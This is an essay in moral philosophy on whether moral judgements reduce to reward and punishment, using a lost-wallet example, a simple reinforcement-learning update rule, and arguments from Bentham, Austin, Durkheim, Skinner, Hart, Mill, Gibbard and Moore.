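# Whether a moral judgement can be reduced to reward and punishment

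## Norms, acts, judgements and motives, and three senses of reduction

A moral judgement is a verdict on something people do or are, such as that a lie was wrong, that a neighbour is a good man, or that a tax is unjust. Rewards and punishments accompany such verdicts. Parents scold, courts impose fines, and guilt is painful even when nobody else punishes the guilty person. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether moral judgement is anything more than reward and punishment. Some philosophers have defined the word "wrong" partly in terms of punishment, and some psychologists have modelled moral judgement as a product of reward learning, the process by which an animal or a computer program comes to repeat actions that were rewarded before.

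Whether moral judgement reduces to reward and punishment depends on whether the claim is about what "wrong" means, what makes an act wrong, or what happens in a person who judges. An example helps to separate these claims. A woman on a late bus finds a wallet containing 200 in cash and a card with the owner's address. She keeps the cash and drops the rest in a bin. The bus has no camera, the owner assumes the wallet fell into the river, and nobody ever learns what she did.

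### What the wallet case holds apart

A moral norm is a general standard that requires, forbids or permits a kind of act. The norm here is "return lost property", and it covers an umbrella left on a bus as well as this wallet. The woman's act is a single event on one evening. If she had posted the wallet back, her act would have been different but the norm would have been the same. Norms can also differ where the act is the same. In a town where everyone accepts "finders keepers", a woman could do the same thing with the same wallet and break no norm that her neighbours hold.

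A moral judgement is someone's verdict that a particular act, person or public policy is right, wrong, good or bad. At first nobody has judged the woman, unless she has judged herself. Suppose that ten years later she tells two friends what she did. One calls it theft, and the other shrugs and says that the owner should have been more careful. There are now two judgements about the act, but the act and the norm are unchanged.

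A sanction is a reward or penalty that other people, the law, God or one's own conscience attach to an act. If the bus had a camera, the woman would be fined, though her act and the norm would be the same. People who have broken no norm can also be sanctioned. A man who picks up his own wallet may be locked up overnight because he looked suspicious doing it. Guilt is a sanction too, so the original case is free of sanctions only if the woman feels no guilt afterwards.

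The wish to be thought honest is a motive. However strongly the woman may have felt it, it gave her no reason to return the wallet, because the bus was empty. If a neighbour had been sitting next to her, the same wish might have led her to return it. Whether a finder is praiseworthy is a separate question, because being praiseworthy means deserving praise whether or not anyone gives it. Someone who posts the wallet back anonymously may deserve praise and never receive it.

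A moral fact, if there is one, is the fact that an act is right or wrong whatever anyone judges. Some philosophers deny that there are any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* summarises the view of error theorists such as John Mackie, who hold that moral words are meant to refer to a special sort of property that nothing has. Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes for or against things rather than describe them.

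If there is a moral fact about the wallet, it held before the friends gave their verdicts and would still hold if both changed their minds. But most philosophers accept supervenience, the thesis that two situations alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally. To change the moral fact, then, one has to change something else about the case, for instance by having the owner leave a note in the wallet that reads "keep it". Disputes about sanction accounts of wrongness are partly about whether the moral fact could change while every sanction, actual and possible, stayed fixed, and a story about a wallet can't settle that by stipulation. The story supports the weaker conclusion that "was it wrong?" and "did anyone punish it?" are different questions.

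### Kinds of moral judgement

The term "moral judgement" covers several kinds of judgement, and an experiment that measures one may miss another. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological literature, Malle (2021) sorts them into evaluations, norm judgements, wrongness judgements and blame.

An evaluation is simply a verdict that something is good or bad. People can evaluate anything, including a painting or a broken leg, and the first electrical signs of an evaluation appear in the brain within 300 to 600 milliseconds. A norm judgement is a verdict that an act is permissible, required or forbidden. People typically make it before the act, to warn or to teach ("you can't just keep that"). It differs from the norm itself, because the speaker may be mistaken about the norm. A wrongness judgement is a verdict that an intentional act has broken a moral norm. In a random sample of 100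 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, Malle found only one about behaviour that was arguably unintentional.

Blame is directed at a person and depends on the most information: what she caused, whether she meant to, her reasons, and whether she could and should have prevented the outcome. If a finder meant to return the wallet but left it out in the rain, people wouldn't readily call what she did morally wrong, though the owner can still blame her for carelessness.

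The evidence that these kinds differ is uneven. In a 2012 study by Linke, which Malle reports, people judged a theft of clothing worth $1,000. Whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad they rated the theft, but not how morally wrong they rated it. Malle and colleagues later used the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a track where it will kill one. Asked beforehand, 65% of participants said that switching was permissible. In a second group, who heard that the protagonist had switched the train, 49% called it wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" were simply the opposite of "permissible".

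Other researchers have not found such gaps. O'Hara and colleagues got nearly the same ratings in 2010 whether they asked if a violation was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Malle suspects this is due to how the questions were posed, since these studies asked about acts already done and used rating scales for verdicts that people usually treat as yes or no. He concedes that nobody has yet run the full comparison. The distinction between wrongness and blame looks somewhat better supported, because in several experiments outcomes affected judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness.

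Malle leaves punishment off the list, which matters for sanction accounts. In the studies he cites, the punishment people recommend depends on how much they blame the offender, and their earlier judgements of wrongness influence the punishment more than the reverse. People also punish less in money games when they can send the other player a note of disapproval instead. The size of the fines people hand out is therefore not a measure of what they think is wrong. However, the sequence of judging first and then punishing describes only how an adult decides what someone else deserves. The adult may still have acquired the habit of judging through years of being scolded.

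### How reward learning works

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, which may be a rat, a child or a program, is not told which act is correct. It acts in some situation and then receives a reward, which is a number or event that makes it more or less likely to repeat what it did. A negative reward is a punishment.

A policy is the rule by which the learner picks an act in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function that gives the probability of each possible act in each state. A value is the learner's running estimate of the reward that follows an act or situation.

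A simple rule for keeping the estimate up to date is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current value of the act, r is the reward that has just followed it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The difference r − V is the error in the prediction. A reward better than the estimate pushes V up and a worse one pushes it down.

Take a man who has never kept a found wallet, so that V starts at 0, and let α be 0.2. He keeps one, the police catch him, and the fine and the embarrassment together come to r = −5. The new value of keeping wallets is

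0 + 0.2 × (−5 − 0) = −1.

He does it again and they catch him again:

−1 + 0.2 × (−5 − (−1)) = −1.8.

The second step is smaller than the first because he now partly expects the penalty. A third fine would take V to −2.44 and a tenth to about −4.46, so V approaches −5 without passing it. V is always a weighted average of the starting estimate and all the rewards so far, with the most recent rewards weighted most heavily.

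The woman on the bus has the cash and no fine, so let r = +5. Her value for keeping wallets rises from 0 to 1, and then to 1.8 after a second unpunished wallet. If returning a wallet has a value of 0 for her, and her policy is to pick the act with the higher value, she will keep the next one too. The norm "return lost property" is not a term in the equation. It has not changed, and it forbids her second act exactly as it forbade her first. The man's value would also recover if the police stopped fining him. Keeping two profitable wallets in a row would raise it from −1.8 to −0.44 and then to about 0.65, while the norm stayed the same.

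This version of the rule uses only the immediate reward. Fuller versions add the estimated value of the situation the act leads to, so a learner can also account for later rewards.

Learners also differ in what they know about where rewards come from. Model-free learning assigns a value to an act based on its past rewards, without representing why those rewards came. The value changes only after the learner repeats the act and gets a new result. Model-based learning uses a model of the world to predict an act's outcomes and assigns value to those outcomes. When the model changes, the act's value can change too, even if the learner has not tried the act since.

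Suppose the woman reads in the newspaper that all buses now carry cameras. If her learning is purely model-free, she will go on keeping wallets until someone catches her, probably more than once, whereas if it is model-based, she may stop that morning. Her model could also include the wallet's owner, who was short of rent money that week. If she places any value on how the owner fares, she will also weigh an outcome that doesn't affect her.

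### Reduction of meaning

Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, defines reductionism in ethics as the view that moral facts or properties are identical to ones that can be expressed in non-moral words. He divides it by how the identity could be known. We can know that a triangle is a three-sided polygon from the meanings of the words, but chemists had to discover that water is H2O. A reduction of moral facts or properties to punishment or reward would be a reduction of meaning if it were like the triangle case, and a reduction of fact if it were like the water case.

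A reduction of meaning is the claim that "wrong" means something about punishment or reward. "Keeping the wallet was wrong" would then mean the same as, for example, "people punish what she did with the wallet". The claim would gain support if everyone who understood both sentences treated them as interchangeable, as they do "bachelor" and "unmarried man".

The standard test on the other side comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). If someone who understands every word of "I see that people punish this, but is it wrong?" can sensibly wonder about the answer, the question is open, and "people punish this" and "this is wrong" apparently differ in meaning. Heathwood sets out an important complaint, that the test proves too much. On a once traditional account, "knows" means "has a justified true belief", yet a person could sensibly wonder whether someone with a justified true belief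 knows. It took counterexamples, cases of justified true belief without knowledge, to refute that account.

By that standard, a counterexample would be an act that competent speakers call wrong with no thought of a penalty, or one that they know people punish but do not call wrong. A definition in terms of *deserved* punishment is harder to refute with such examples, but "deserved" is itself a moral word, so the definition would still not be in non-moral terms. Testing these definitions is mostly a task for philosophers, but interviews are also relevant, because a child who calls an act wrong and adds that nobody would punish it is at least not using "wrong" to mean "punished".

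### Reduction of fact

A reduction of fact is the claim that an act is wrong because of its link to punishment or reward, whatever the word "wrong" means. Moore's test, in its original form, does not refute this claim. Before modern chemistry, people who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether water was H2O, even though it was.

The word "makes" matters in that definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), philosophers use "reduce" both for identity, which runs in both directions, and for dependence on something more basic, which runs in one. Someone who believes that people punish all wrong acts and no others, and that they do so *because* the acts are wrong, accepts a perfect match between wrongness and punishment but still rejects the reduction.

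Supporting the claim would therefore require showing that wrongness and punishment match in every actual and possible case, and then giving a reason to think that punishment explains wrongness. Even a necessary match may not show that they are identical. For example, every straight-sided figure with three angles also has three sides, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still disagree about whether being triangular and being trilateral are one property or two.

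Two cases with the same sanctions but different moral standing would be evidence against this claim. The wallet case looks promising, since many people would call the act wrong even though no sanction followed. A defender can reply that the link is to the punishment the woman would have received had anyone known, and the argument is then about possible punishments and who would inflict them. General moral facts raise a similar difficulty. Genocide could be wrong in a world where nobody had ever committed it or been punished for it.

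Supervenience gives reductionists some support. If moral facts are non-moral facts under another description, that explains why moral facts cannot differ unless non-moral facts do, and Heathwood calls this explanation hard to beat. But it doesn't favour a reduction to punishment in particular, because the owner's loss of the wallet and the broken expectation that strangers will hand things in are non-moral facts too.

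Experiments can do little to settle this claim. A survey can show what people punish and what they call wrong, but not whether those judgements are correct. If error theorists are right, there are no moral facts to reduce, but the question of how people come to make moral judgements is unchanged.

### Reduction of process

A reduction of process is the claim that judging an act wrong is nothing more than the working of learned reward values. On the simplest version, judging that keeping wallets is wrong is the same thing as having a negative V for keeping wallets. Two findings would support the claim. The first is that experimenters can shift people's judgements by changing only their reward history. The second is that a model containing only learned values predicts people's verdicts, including verdicts on acts they have never encountered.

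It would count against the claim if a judgement changed while the reward history stayed the same. For example, the friend who called it theft might drop the charge as soon as they hear about a note that read "keep it". A judgement that persisted despite a change in the values would also be evidence against the claim. The woman may have a value of 1.8 for keeping wallets and still say that what she did was wrong. This second case is less decisive than it looks, because the rewards for keeping wallets are separate from the rewards for *calling* it wrong. She may have earned approval all her life for condemning theft, and a reward theorist can assign a separate value to saying "that was wrong".

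Malle suggests that some prohibitions may be intuitive because a strong history of reinforcement has made the act itself feel aversive. He finds this less plausible for requirements, such as standing in line or keeping a promise one would rather break, where the socially accepted act replaces the one a person would prefer. On his account, a wrongness judgement needs at least a relevant norm, the perception that the act was intentional, and the conclusion that it broke the norm, none of which a single stored number contains.

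The strength of the claim depends largely on how generously one reads "nothing more". The model-free version is bold and fairly easy to test. A model-based version fits far more of what people say, because a model may contain anything, including owners, intentions and notes in wallets. But if the model already represents norms and other people's intentions, those representations may explain most of the judgement, and it becomes doubtful that anyone has reduced judgement to *reward*.

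### Which evidence bears on which claim

If "wrong" meant "punished", then being wrong would just be being punished, so a reduction of meaning implies a reduction of fact. The water example shows that a reduction of fact does not imply a reduction of meaning. The claim about process is independent of both. If a child learns her multiplication tables for gold stars, the stars may fully explain why she says that seven eights are fifty-six, but the truth of what she says does not depend on them.

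People often use Moore's phrase "the naturalistic fallacy" to cover a further claim, that one can derive an "ought" from wholly non-moral premises. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, separates this claim from the others. If researchers found that people stop calling an act wrong once it brings rewards, that finding would be a non-moral premise. Concluding that the act is permissible would also require a moral premise.

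| Kind of evidence | Meaning | Fact | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Direct: tests of synonymy, counterexamples | Direct: cases, order of explanation | Clarifies the claim, cannot confirm it |
| Interviews with children and offenders | Some: whether speakers separate "wrong" from "punished" | None directly | Some: which reasons people give for a verdict |
| Models and experiments of reward learning | Little | None directly | Direct |
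| Studies of fines and punishment | Little | None directly | Some: whether a new sanction shifts judgement or only conduct |
| Formal work on artificial agents | None directly | None directly | Some: whether a reward signal can carry a norm at all |
| Behaviour of trained language models | Little | None directly | Some: whether training on approval yields moral verdicts |

If a program trained only by reward gave moral verdicts indistinguishable from a thoughtful person's, that would show that reward can be enough to produce such verdicts. Humans might still reach theirs in another way.

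## Philosophical arguments for and against defining wrongness by sanctions

Philosophers who tie wrongness to punishment disagree about whether the punishment must be actual or only deserved. On an *actual-sanction account*, an act is wrong because of penalties that other people, the law or God impose or are liable to impose on it. On a *deserved-sanction account*, an act is wrong if whoever did it ought to suffer some penalty, even if nobody imposes one. The woman who kept the wallet on the bus escaped every penalty, so the crudest actual-sanction account implies that she did nothing wrong, even though she may have deserved a penalty.

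### Bentham's sanctions and Austin's duties

Austin and Mill took over much of the vocabulary of Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, but Bentham held neither account. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) he listed four sources of pain and pleasure that can give a rule "binding force". The physical sanction comes from the ordinary course of nature, the political from judges who carry out the sovereign's will, the moral or popular from the people one happens to deal with, and the religious from God. He illustrates them with a man who loses his goods in a fire, where the same loss can come from any of the four. If the man forgot to put out his candle, the loss is a punishment of the physical sanction. If a magistrate ordered it, the sanction is political. It is moral if a neighbour withheld help out of dislike for his character, and religious if God sent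 the fire in displeasure at a sin.

Bentham opens his chapter by claiming that the happiness of the community is the only standard to which a legislator should make people conform. He adds that only pain or pleasure can make them do so. He therefore uses sanctions to explain motive and happiness to judge conduct, so a rule backed by heavy penalties could still be a bad one. He also warned legislators that the moral and religious sanctions would be either their rivals or their allies. For instance, a ban on duelling will be hard to enforce if gentlemen shun anyone who declines a challenge.

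In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the legal philosopher John Austin defined duty in terms of commands backed by penalties. On his account, someone gives a command, however politely, when they express a wish and are able and willing to harm the listener for ignoring it. The listener's duty is a liability to that harm, which Austin called the sanction. He thought that "command", "duty" and "sanction" named one complex idea, each emphasizing a different part of it.

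William Paley, an earlier moralist, had held that a duty requires a "violent" motive for obeying. Austin replied that "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough to create a duty, and that a greater evil or chance only strengthens it. He also thought Bentham was mistaken to count rewards as sanctions, because an offer persuades people but doesn't oblige them. If a law promises a tenth of the cash to anyone who hands in a wallet, the finder gains a right to the tenth, and the only new duty falls on whoever has to pay it.

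Austin used the term "positive morality" for the rules that people in fact set for one another outside the law, including the law of honour and the rules of fashion. He did not equate right and wrong with public opinion, and held that these rules deserve approval if they conform to the law of God. But God's laws are commands too, so having a duty under them still means being liable to suffer harm for disobeying. Austin's is therefore an actual-sanction account, with God as the final enforcer.

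### Durkheim and Skinner

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim used punishment to identify which rules are moral. In *Détermination du fait moral*, a talk to the Société française de Philosophie, Durkheim (1906) observed that practical techniques also have rules of conduct. To tell the two kinds of rule apart, he looked at what happens when someone breaks them. A person who ignores a rule of hygiene and touches something infectious may fall ill, and anyone who analysed the act could have predicted the illness. A person who kills may face blame or prison, but analysing the killing itself would reveal neither consequence. Durkheim reserved the word "sanction" for consequences of this second kind, which follow because the act broke an existing rule. Bentham's physical sanction would not qualify under this definition. Durkheim also counted praise as a sanction, because it follows from an act's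 conformity with a rule.

Durkheim supports this with cases in which people blame the same act in one setting but not in another. He says people condemn homicide in peacetime but not in war because no precept forbids it in war. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because someone can distinguish shooting an armed attacker from shooting a shopkeeper by pointing to the attacker's rifle, without appealing to a rule.

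Durkheim used "moral fact" to mean a rule, in force in a particular society, that has these observable marks. He did not mean a fact that makes an act right or wrong regardless of what anyone judges, and he expressly postponed the question of whether a society's morality is good. He also was not trying to capture what ordinary speakers mean. He called his definition provisional and compared it to the zoologist's use of "fish", which differs slightly from everyone else's. Prokofʼev recounts in *The Problem of Moral Sanctions in the Works of Emile Durkheim* that Durkheim's earlier *Rules of Sociological Method* had defined the moral sanction as diffuse condemnation by public opinion.

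The sanction is also only half of Durkheim's description of moral rules. He agreed with Kant that moral rules bind people simply because they command, but he thought nobody can pursue an end to which they are wholly indifferent. A moral act must also seem desirable, though this kind of desire always involves some effort against one's own nature. In acts of heroism the attraction predominates and the sense of obligation may almost disappear, while other acts depend almost entirely on discipline. Durkheim refused to derive either feature from the other. He argued that if people had duties only because duty attracted them, the notion of duty would vanish, because an obligation has to be able to go against desire.

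The psychologist B. F. Skinner came closest to equating values with rewards. He wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that "Good things are positive reinforcers," a sentence quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 6* (2021). On his view, calling something good or bad classifies it by its reinforcing effects. He treated "ought" the same way, so "You ought to tell the truth" is roughly a prediction that if other people's approval reinforces you, telling the truth will bring you reinforcement.

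In *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, Rottschaefer (1982) distinguishes positive reinforcers, negative reinforcers and punishment by their effects on behaviour. A positive reinforcer makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A negative reinforcer makes people more likely to do whatever avoids it, such as getting up to switch off a shrill alarm. Punishment makes behaviour less likely. None of these is the same as pleasure or pain. In Skinner's view, nutritious food is reinforcing because it keeps the organism working well and helps the species survive, and its taste is at most a clue to this. "Good" is therefore relational, since a thing is good for someone on whom it has these effects.

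This is a theory of good and bad in general, so it fits what Malle calls evaluations better than it fits verdicts of wrongness.

### Undetected wrongs and punished innocents

Austin had a reply to the wallet case. When the woman pocketed the cash, there was at least a small chance that another passenger had seen her, so she was liable to a penalty and had a duty to return the wallet. But Austin also said that an obligation grows stronger with the size of the evil and the chance of incurring it. Suppose the fine is 400, and the chance of paying it is one in two on a bus with a camera and one in 10,000 on a bus without one. The expected fine is then 200 on the first bus and 0.04 on the second. Austin gave no formula, but by his reasoning the woman's obligation is much weaker on the bus without a camera. Most people would say that the camera affects her chance of being fined but not her obligation.

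H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). We can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation to report for military service but ran no risk of punishment because he had fled the country or bribed the officials. This would be a contradiction if having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience. Hart's more basic objection was that people who accept a rule treat a breach as a reason and justification for a hostile reaction, not just as grounds for predicting one.

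Hart's best-known example is a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. A victim who hands it over can say afterwards that he "was obliged to", but it would be odd for him to say that he "had an obligation" or "had a duty" to do so. Saying that he was obliged describes his beliefs and motives, namely that he expected harm and gave up the money to avoid it. Someone can have an obligation whatever he believes or fears. The gunman fully meets Austin's definition of a commander, because he has expressed a wish and is able and willing to do harm if the victim ignores it. Austin's definition therefore implies that the victim has a duty to pay.

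A defender of Austin could say that only penalties from a whole community count. But suppose a whole village, by long custom, beats anyone who gives water to a traveller of a despised caste. A villager who refuses the traveller water was perhaps obliged to. It is much harder to accept that he had a duty to let the traveller go thirsty, and the number of people threatening him doesn't seem to change that. Austin himself would answer that the custom breaks the law of God. But if God's law binds only because God can punish, God is like a gunman whom nobody can escape. If it binds because God's commands are just, the duty comes from their justice and not, as Austin claimed, from the penalty.

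Hart still gave sanctions a role in his account of obligation. He held that people speak of a rule as imposing obligations when the demand for conformity is insistent and the social pressure behind it is serious. This pressure helps to identify which rules impose obligations, but someone who says that a neighbour has an obligation does not mean that the neighbour faces such pressure.

People also suffer penalties for innocent acts. A court may convict a man of a theft he didn't commit, and a teacher under some regimes may go to prison for teaching girls to read. On a crude actual-sanction account, teaching them was wrong because it led to prison. Skinner's version has particular trouble with such cases. In a passage collected by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021), he says that evolution could produce only a process in which a reinforcer strengthens any behaviour it follows, regardless of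 how the behaviour produced the consequence. Punishment that merely happens to follow an act can presumably discourage it just as well. If police lock up a man after he picks up his own wallet, he may hesitate next time even though he did nothing wrong.

Durkheim's account handles the wrongly convicted man better. It holds that a sanction follows from the breach of a rule, so the man's punishment is not a sanction for something he did. But this means the rule must exist before the sanction. Durkheim described the sanction as a reagent, a substance that a chemist adds to make a property visible. On this view, a sanction reveals that an act is wrong without making it wrong, just as litmus paper turns red in acid without making the liquid acidic.

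In the 1970s, philosophers used the example of sadists to raise a version of the same difficulty for Skinner. Gilbert Fulmer pointed out that the suffering of others reinforced the emperor Caligula, so on Skinner's definition it would seem to have been good. Rottschaefer replies that Fulmer and others confused reinforcement with pleasure, and that Skinner's science deals with reinforcers that hold for the species and are tied to healthy functioning and survival. This reply avoids counting whatever an individual enjoys as good, but it also changes the definition. If watching torture made Caligula more likely to order it again, it was a positive reinforcer for him in the sense given above. To exclude it, Skinner has to appeal to what makes people and societies function well, which makes functioning well the standard and reinforcement only a guide to it.

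### Punishing what one would know about

A more careful version of the actual-sanction account doesn't require anyone to impose a penalty. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it over, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, an act could be wrong if people *would* punish it if they knew exactly what happened. On this account, the woman did wrong because her neighbours would have condemned her had they known, while the wrongly convicted man did nothing wrong because they would have released him. The woman's obligation is also equally strong whether or not the bus has a camera.

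Still, the villagers know who gave the traveller water, and more facts about the traveller, such as where he was born and how thirsty he was, need not change their minds. A defender of the definition could accept that giving water is wrong in that village. People would then contradict each other much less than they seem to. If a visitor says "it was right to give him water" and a villager says "it was wrong", they appear to disagree, but each would be truthfully reporting the dispositions of a different group.

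Requiring full knowledge can also change the act being judged. A doctor falsely tells a dying patient that his estranged brother forgave him, and the patient dies in peace. The lie may have been permissible. But if everyone knew about the lie, the patient would know too, and he would be distraught. His family might well punish the doctor for an injury that never actually occurred. One can fix this by imagining observers who know all about the actual event but take no part in it, though one must then specify who they are.

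To get the right answers about the village, a defender of the dispositional account will choose observers who are well informed and impartial, and who don't despise people for their caste. The penalties that matter are then those that decent people would impose, and "decent" is a moral word. "Impartial" can be non-moral if it means only that the observers have no personal stake, but such observers may still share the village's contempt for the traveller. The dispositional account therefore tends to become the deserved-sanction account as its defenders correct it.

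### Mill on what people ought to suffer for

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill described a similar shift in the history of the idea of justice. He noted that the Latin *justum* is a form of *jussum*, meaning what has been ordered, and he thought the original idea of justice was conformity to law. This idea satisfied people who believed their laws came from God. The Greeks and Romans knew that human beings had made their laws and could make bad ones, so they came to call it unjust to break laws that *ought* to exist, and to call bad laws themselves unjust.

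Mill then generalised from justice to morality. He says that we do not call anything wrong unless we mean that a person "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it". The punishment may come from the law, other people's opinion or the person's own conscience. A duty, he says, is something that may be *exacted* from a person like a debt. There may be good reasons not to exact it in a particular case, but the person would have no right to complain if someone did. Mill uses this test to separate what is wrong from what is merely regrettable. We may admire a neighbour who gives half her income to a hospital, and even think less of one who gives nothing, without thinking that the second neighbour should suffer for it.

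*Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* reads Mill's passage on wrongness and punishment as an observation about his audience, who call an act wrong when they believe the person who did it ought to be punished. This observation allowed Mill to fit into utilitarianism the ordinary conviction that failing to help people with no acknowledged claim on us is often inexpedient without being immoral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill kept his predecessors' claim that one should assess persons, actions and institutions by how well they promote happiness, but changed their view of how happiness relates to duty.

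Mill's formula gives mostly the right answers in the cases that are hard for a definition based on actual sanctions. The woman on the bus ought at least to have a bad conscience, even if hers is clear. The teacher should not have gone to prison, and neither the gunman's victim nor the generous villager deserves to suffer for disobeying. But the formula contains "ought", which is hard to remove. Suppose that "the woman ought to be punished" means that some judge has a duty to punish her. By Mill's definition, the judge has this duty only if he ought to be punished for neglecting it. That requires a second judge with a duty to punish the first, and so on without end. Suppose instead that it means only that someone *may* punish her. This means that punishing her isn't wrong, so the definition of "wrong" is circular. "Deserves to be punished" has the same problem, because saying that someone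 deserves a penalty means that it would be just to impose it, which is itself a moral judgement.

A circular definition can still be true and informative. A child who learns that a creditor is someone who has a debtor, and that a debtor is someone who has a creditor, has learned something about lending. Mill may likewise have found a real connection between wrongness and deserved punishment, but if the "ought" in "ought to be punished" is a moral one, he has not reduced wrongness to punishment.

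Mill had a possible way out because he was a utilitarian. He says he can give no reason why society ought to protect a person's rights except general utility. Applied to punishment, this suggests that an act is wrong if penalising acts of that kind produces more happiness than leaving them unpunished. If happiness can be described without moral words, this definition would reduce wrongness to facts about happiness and punishment.

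The utility reading runs into trouble because punishment can be useful for reasons that have nothing to do with the act. Suppose that marriages between two religious groups harm nobody, but that a mob will riot and kill twenty people unless the authorities fine every couple who marry across the line. The fines cause some misery, but far less than the riots would, so on this reading the marriages are wrong. Most people would say that the authorities at best had an excuse for punishing something innocent. The expense or harm of punishing causes a similar distortion. If a state could no longer afford courts, and guilt had become so crippling that even a bad conscience did more harm than good, theft would stop being wrong on this reading, although the victims would lose as much as before.

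Mill's remark about exacting a debt suggests that he didn't want wrongness to depend on whether each penalty is useful. Someone who is spared punishment for reasons of prudence has still neglected a duty. But the reason that person would have had no right to complain if punished is, again, apparently a moral one.

### Gibbard on guilt and anger

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), developed a version of Mill's idea that does not rely on legal punishment. Roughly, an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for other people to be angry about it, whether or not anyone actually feels this way. It makes sense for the woman on the bus to feel guilty even if she doesn't, and it does not make sense to be angry at the generous villager even if the whole village is.

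The rough version needs a correction for excuses. A man who has just learned of his son's death shouts something vicious at a friend. The friend may think that the remark was wrong but that it makes no sense to be angry with him. Gibbard therefore separates being wrong from being to blame. An act is wrong if it violates a standard that a person in a normal frame of mind would be to blame for violating out of a lack of serious motivation to respect it. It has to make sense for that hypothetical person to feel guilty and for others to be angry with them. This account fits the difference that Malle's review found between wrongness and blame better than Mill's single formula does.

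A critic can object that if guilt is the feeling that one has done wrong, it can't help to define "wrong". Gibbard answers that one can identify guilt and anger by their causes and by what they lead people to do. Anger makes people hostile towards someone for something they did, and guilt prompts that person to make amends, which calms the anger. This description doesn't mention wrongness, but philosophers disagree about whether it distinguishes guilt from shame or from fear of angry people.

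The phrase "makes sense" causes a further difficulty, which Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen named the "wrong kind of reason" problem in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004). They discussed value in general, but the problem also applies to guilt. Suppose a demon will kill five people unless a woman who *returned* a wallet feels guilty for returning it. She has an excellent reason to feel guilty, so in one sense guilt makes more sense for her than any other feeling, but returning the wallet was still not wrong. The case of the mob and the marriages has the same structure, with fines instead of guilt.

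One reply is that the threat gives her a reason to *want* to feel guilty, or to take a pill that would make her feel guilty, but no reason for guilt itself. Belief seems to work the same way. If someone offers a man a large sum to believe that the Earth is flat, he has a reason to wish he believed it, but the money isn't evidence that it is flat. Gibbard makes roughly this distinction between whether a feeling makes sense and whether it makes sense to want it.

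Another reply distinguishes between reasons that come from the object of a feeling and reasons that come from the benefits of having it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that this is enough, because one can redescribe the benefit as a feature of the object. For example, returning the wallet has the feature that five people will die unless the woman feels guilty about it. Excluding such features would require saying which features of an act are relevant to guilt, and the obvious candidates are those that bear on whether the act was wrong.

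Some philosophers define wrong acts as those for which guilt is *fitting*, and take fittingness as basic. A demon who threatens people unless they feel guilty is then no counterexample, because his threat makes guilt useful but not fitting. But if fitting guilt is in turn defined as guilt for having done wrong, the definition is circular, like Mill's. If fittingness is instead a normative relation that cannot be explained further, the definition avoids circularity but does not reduce wrongness to anything a psychologist could observe.

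Gibbard, a non-cognitivist, holds that someone who says guilt makes sense is expressing acceptance of norms that permit the feeling. He doesn't try to state in non-normative words what it is for guilt to make sense. On his account, the friend who calls the woman a thief accepts norms that permit anger at her. The account thus explains moral talk by the acceptance of norms for guilt and anger, not by a prediction of how much guilt and anger there will be.

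### Moore's open question

Moore's open-question test counts against defining "wrong" as "punished", because someone who knows that people punish an act can still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. A juror may ask this about an act forbidden by a law she has sworn to apply. Moore himself was mainly concerned with the word "good", and beyond his claim about its meaning, he held that goodness itself is a simple property, distinct from every natural one.

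Heathwood's complaint that the test proves too much applies mainly to subtle definitions, like the traditional definition of knowledge. "Punished" is not a subtle definition of "wrong", and people who understand both words can produce counterexamples immediately. For the deserved-sanction account, though, the question "She deserves punishment for it, but was it wrong?" sounds nearly closed, which is some evidence that Mill was right about a connection in meaning. The reverse question, "It was wrong, but does she deserve punishment?", is more open, because of cases like the bereaved father's.

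Durkheim and Skinner both faced the open question in their own work. Durkheim held that to want a morality other than the one implied by the nature of one's society is to deny that society, and so to deny oneself. He admitted that one could legitimately ask whether people should deny themselves, and then postulated that "nous avons raison de vouloir vivre" (we are right to want to live). Skinner's theory rests on the survival of cultures. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he imagined someone asking why they should care whether a particular kind of economic system survives, and said the honest answer was "There is no good reason why you should be concerned". He added that a culture is worse off if it hasn't convinced its members otherwise. In a hostile review in The New York Review of Books, Noam Chomsky argued more harshly that any social recommendations found in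 Skinner's remarks follow from his science no more than their opposites do.

None of this shows that wrongness and punishment are different *properties*. Naturalists reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still name one property, as "water" and "H2O" name one substance. In the 1980s Richard Boyd and other philosophers worked out how moral words might do the same. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use over time. H2O regulated people's use of "water" before anyone had heard of H2O. Some property could regulate the use of "wrong" in the same way, and people would have to investigate to find out which one.

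A reductionist can give up the claim that "wrong" means "punished" and propose instead that liability to punishment in fact regulates our use of "wrong". But people call some acts wrong while knowing that nobody will punish them, and call some punished acts right, so if punishment regulates their use of the word, it does so badly. Harm to other people seems a better candidate, though it has difficulties too, such as wrongs that hurt nobody.

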